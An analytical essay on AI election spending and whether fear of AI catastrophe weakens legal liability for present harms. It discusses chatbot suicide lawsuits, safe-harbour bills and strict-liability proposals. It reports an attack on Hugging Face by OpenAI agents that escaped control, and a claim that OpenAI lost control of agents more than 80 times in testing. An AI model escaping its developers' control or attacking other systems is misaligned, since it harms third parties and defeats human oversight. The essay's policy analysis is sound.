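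Election spending shows the split more clearly. Most of the money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

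Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Public First's parent organisation, Public First Action, put its total at more than $80 million at the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Although their side had less money, groups that favoured stronger safety rules had spent more on the 2026 elections by late June, nearly $28 million compared with $22 million from groups that wanted lighter regulation, according to Fortune (2026).

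Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and has since given more. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that the money could not go towards elections. Even with that condition, a gift that pays for an organisation's other work leaves it free to spend other donors' money on candidates. Citation Needed, which tracks these networks, notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business. They may be right, but if safety rules benefited large AI companies in general, OpenAI's president and two of its best-known investors would have little reason to spend tens of millions of dollars opposing them.

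The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. For the November general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won.

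AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races over the cycle, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Election results may understate the money's influence, since a legislator who saw what happened to Bores could decide not to write an AI law, though this did not deter at least the sponsors of the December bills.

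## Whether talk of catastrophe weakens liability for present harms

A company that escapes strict safety rules can still lose a lot of money in court, and critics think talk of catastrophe could help companies avoid that liability too. Juries and journalists might blame the machine rather than the company, legislators might replace ordinary law with rules written for rare disasters, or companies might get a safe harbour in exchange for publishing safety plans. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but argue that people who praise AI as a saviour or fear it as an existential threat fail to address the real questions of responsibility.

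### The law that already applies

Most American injury claims against companies rest on negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, an injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a harm it could have foreseen. Product liability is stricter in principle, because the seller of a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the seller was. The defect can lie in the manufacture, the design or a missing warning. In practice, many courts judge a design by asking whether a reasonable, safer one existed, which is close to asking whether the seller took reasonable care. The court also has to accept that the item is a product, which is not obvious for a chatbot.

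On 25 April 2023, a month after the pause letter and a month before the statement on extinction, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement on automated systems. They said that their existing powers covered these systems just as they covered other practices. A lender that relies on an algorithm, for example, still has to tell applicants why it turned them down. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute want governments to enforce these existing laws.

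Some courts have applied liability law to AI systems. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday on the theory that it was acting as the employers' agent. He alleged that its screening software had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

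### Blaming the machine

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made the accusation most directly. In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (September 2026), Ringer wrote that AI companies "launder responsibility to the tools they build". Ringer argued that they encourage the public to imagine a machine that decides on its own to disempower humanity, when the companies themselves are "making deliberate decisions to disempower other humans".

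Ringer's opening example is a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which twenty-seven Fields Medal winners had signed. In it they complain about companies that treat famous open problems as benchmarks and rush out the results, although the title suggests that something is wrong with the software. Ringer then turns to the attack on Hugging Face, which many people had described as the work of rogue agents.

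AI Now's staff took a similar line in the *New York Times* on 26 October, when Boyan Milanov complained about the companies' poor security. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, Kate Brennan steered a discussion of rules for AI companies from abstract risk towards harm by companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy". Jacob Coxon had used almost the same words about Anthropic and OpenAI when he resigned in September, warning of extinction, so people who fear catastrophe evidently don't have to excuse the companies.

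Wording can still affect whom the public blames. *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility*, an essay from The Verge, points out that the attack on Hugging Face can be described as something OpenAI did after losing control of its tools, or as something a succession of AI "civilizations" did. AIhub published a more academic version of the argument, in which calling software a moral agent because it can work unattended becomes a way to deflect responsibility.

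A company would have difficulty persuading a court that its AI system, rather than the company, is responsible for harm. Air Canada came close to making this argument in a case that a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024. Its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline denied responsibility for the chatbot's advice, and the tribunal understood it to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

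California has since ruled out this argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, no one who developed, modified or used an AI system can defend a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen what the system would do. The law is less settled elsewhere. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (August 2026) called responsibility for an AI that acts on its own an untested legal question.

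Ringer's worry has more force in criminal law. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally break into a computer. If nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack another company, prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone.

A proposal from people who worry about catastrophe would close a similar gap by treating the AI system as an actor. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a July 2026 post on an AI safety forum, suggests holding a company that deploys a model liable for the model's actions as if the company had taken them. Where the law requires intent, courts would ask whether the AI acted with intent, "even if no-one at the company did so". Employers already have to pay for much of the harm their employees do at work, even though employees can act and form intentions themselves. Describing an AI system as an agent therefore protects its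 maker only if the law lets responsibility stop with the agent.

### How Character.AI and OpenAI defended themselves

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversation with one of the company's chatbots. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed their technology. Garcia claimed that the chatbot was a defective product, that the company had been negligent and that it had failed to warn parents of the danger.

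Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. It argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive speech, including a chatbot's, and that ideas and expression are not products. The first argument came closest to treating the chatbot as the actor, because it did not require a human speaker.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed the product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and she kept Google in the case. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling therefore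 remains an early decision by one trial judge that no appeal court reviewed.

OpenAI used different arguments against Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued it in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI released the model without testing it properly. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, since its terms forbade use by anyone under 18 without a parent's consent and any use for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

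These defences do not seem to have reached a jury. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have combined many of the private suits against OpenAI in one proceeding. Lawyers filed four more in the same county in October 2026.

A woman is also suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

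None of these arguments depends on existential risk, and it would have been odd for the defendants to raise it. They described chatbots as a medium for expression, or as a useful service that a customer had misused. A jury would be less inclined to blame a teenager for misusing a product if its maker had just called it dangerous enough to threaten humanity. Fear of extinction might still have reduced liability by influencing which cases prosecutors and lawyers chose to bring, but the number of suits has grown quickly alongside the warnings. On 14 October 2026, a month after the chief executives called for a slowdown, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. They accuse it of making false claims about safety, exposing children to harm and collecting their data without proper consent.

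The attorneys general are also using promises that OpenAI made about more distant dangers. They cite the company's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as evidence of what they see as a façade of safety. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### New rules for rare disasters

A law about catastrophe doesn't cancel the law of negligence unless legislators write it to do so. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have added its duties to those in other laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act likewise leave injured people free to sue.

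The danger would come from a federal statute that overrode state law, because American injury law is mostly state law. If Congress passed weak rules on extreme risks and barred states from regulating AI in any other way, a company could argue that Garcia's and the Raines' claims were a form of state regulation and were therefore barred too, unless the statute carefully preserved the right to sue. But people who dismiss talk of catastrophe have wanted to override state laws at least as much as the companies have, and the three federal bills of December 2026, which take catastrophe seriously, would not override stronger state laws.

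Some opponents of new rules now recommend liability as the alternative. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) criticises the investor Joe Lonsdale for using the principle that companies should pay for the damage they cause as an argument against regulation. Marcus wants both liability and regulation. He goes too far in calling liability "pointless" without the right regulation, since Garcia obtained a settlement without a special AI statute. Regulation would still help people like her, because a company that has broken a safety rule will find it harder to convince a jury that it took reasonable care.

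Social media shows what liability can achieve where legislators do little. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, the law professor Ellen Goodman said that Congress went three decades without a framework for social media, which left the job of regulating it to tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence). Her latest example was Meta's $17 billion settlement with state attorneys general in 2026. The settlement took many years, however, and children used the products in the meantime.

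Governments have weakened liability for some present harms, but not out of fear of extinction. In April 2025 Donald Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. Biased software often discriminates in this way, so the order removed much of the force of the 2023 joint statement. Trump presented the order as a defence of merit. In the same year the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans will get some of that protection from a revised law on defective products, which explicitly covers software and applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026.

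### Safety plans in return for a safe harbour

OpenAI has backed at least one bill that closely fits the critics' description. In April 2026, Wired reported that the company supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that defined "critical harms" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer that had published its safety and transparency reports would have been liable for these harms only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, not through ordinary carelessness.

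Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risk, both opposed the bill. The frontier AI law Illinois adopted in July was a different bill, SB 315.

This is good evidence that a leading company has sought protection from liability in return for publishing documents. But SB 3444 would have protected it only from claims over mass disasters, so Adam Raine's parents could still have sued, and so could a single patient or job applicant. People who fear catastrophe had the most to lose from the bill, which helps to explain why some of them fought it.

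Another proposal, California's SB 813, dealt more directly with present harms. In its early 2025 form, it would have let private bodies certify AI systems, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Its supporters wanted the certifiers to assess extreme risks as well as ordinary ones. The bill stalled in committee that spring. If it had passed, a certificate that mostly concerned bioweapons might have helped a company defeat a claim about a teenager's death, which would have given critics a strong example of talk of catastrophe weakening liability for present harms.

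Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act, also from 2025, would have protected developers from liability when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products, provided the developers published a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour. A patient whose doctor relied on a model's faulty diagnosis might have been able to sue only the doctor. Lummis argued that clear rules would encourage innovation, which shows that a safe harbour for present harms can be justified without talk of extinction.

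Publishing a safety framework can help a company in court even without a formal safe harbour. Its lawyer can tell the jury that the company was careful because it wrote a plan and followed it. If every large company has written an equally modest plan, the lawyer can also call that the industry's standard. Juries don't have to accept these arguments, but the chance that they may is a reason to set minimum standards by law, which SB 53 does not do.

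### Weil's proposal and other plans for stricter liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed using liability to prevent a disaster too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), he argued that developers of advanced AI should pay for the harm their systems cause whether or not they were careless, a rule courts already apply to blasting with explosives. He also wanted developers to carry insurance, and courts to award punitive damages (money beyond the victim's loss) after small accidents that could easily have been much worse.

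Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million, but the developer would go bankrupt before paying anything close to $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it account for the full loss. Suppose the same fault also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $5 million accident. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected liability would rise by $10 million, which equals the expected loss from the disaster. The developer would then have a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the danger.

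For this calculation, a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The United States Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will be constitutional. An award of nine times the $5 million in compensation would be $45 million, less than a twentieth of what Weil's method requires here.

Even a reduced version of Weil's proposal would make companies pay more for accidents happening now, but it would help the victims of some present harms much more than others. Weil would add punitive damages when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, because the break-in is a warning of something larger, which a biased hiring program probably isn't.

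Others have since made related proposals. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, written soon after the Hugging Face attack, also wants the law to treat advanced AI as an unusually dangerous activity. He admits that this won't ease fears of extinction, but thinks it makes sense for models that do mundane office work and occasionally hack infrastructure or scam people. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues.

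SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue a developer whose breach of the bill caused death, injury or property damage. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later breach. Given the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum for a first breach would have been at least $10 million. Developers could not have used their contracts with customers to escape liability under the bill. These terms were aimed at disasters, but they show that fear of a disaster led legislators to try to increase companies' legal exposure.

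The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. What happened to Hugging Face fits that description. The bill may do less for the Raines, because their son was a ChatGPT user rather than a third party. The draft had one Republican backer in early December, so it is far from becoming law.

Some politicians now respond to warnings of catastrophe by calling for liability, which critics say the warnings prevent. Marcus quotes Senator Josh Hawley, who said in September that chief executives were announcing the end of the world and wanted an exemption from competition law "as a reward". Hawley suggested instead making them liable for whatever their bots did.

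### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He claims the company misled the public and that its dangerous experiments are a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community that the state can ask a court to stop. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it does business and give up any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

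In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta begins by dismissing "science fiction fantasies" about a rogue machine and calls the incident OpenAI's attack. He says it was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Much of this reasoning is close to Ringer's.

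But Bonta relies on warnings of catastrophe to support it. He says that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it can't credibly claim to be surprised that its own models carried one out. He also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". By his account, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

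OpenAI first responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This is the closest the company has come to using the danger of AI as an excuse, though its spokesman was speaking to a reporter rather than a judge. The argument is risky for a defendant because a careful laboratory would have prepared for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

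The court has not yet decided whether Bonta is right, and a public-nuisance claim may be a poor fit for software testing. He also wants changes in conduct, not compensation for people harmed by chatbots or biased algorithms. Still, the suit shows how a prosecutor can use a company's warnings as evidence against it.

If that works, companies may decide to warn and investigate less. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* identifies this as a weakness of negligence law. A developer that studies a risk and then releases its model anyway has produced evidence for anyone who later sues, so a developer that never looked may be in a better position. Under no-fault liability, a developer would have to pay whether or not it had studied the risk, so it would lose much less by studying it. Bonta already accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public blog posts and redacted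 messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.
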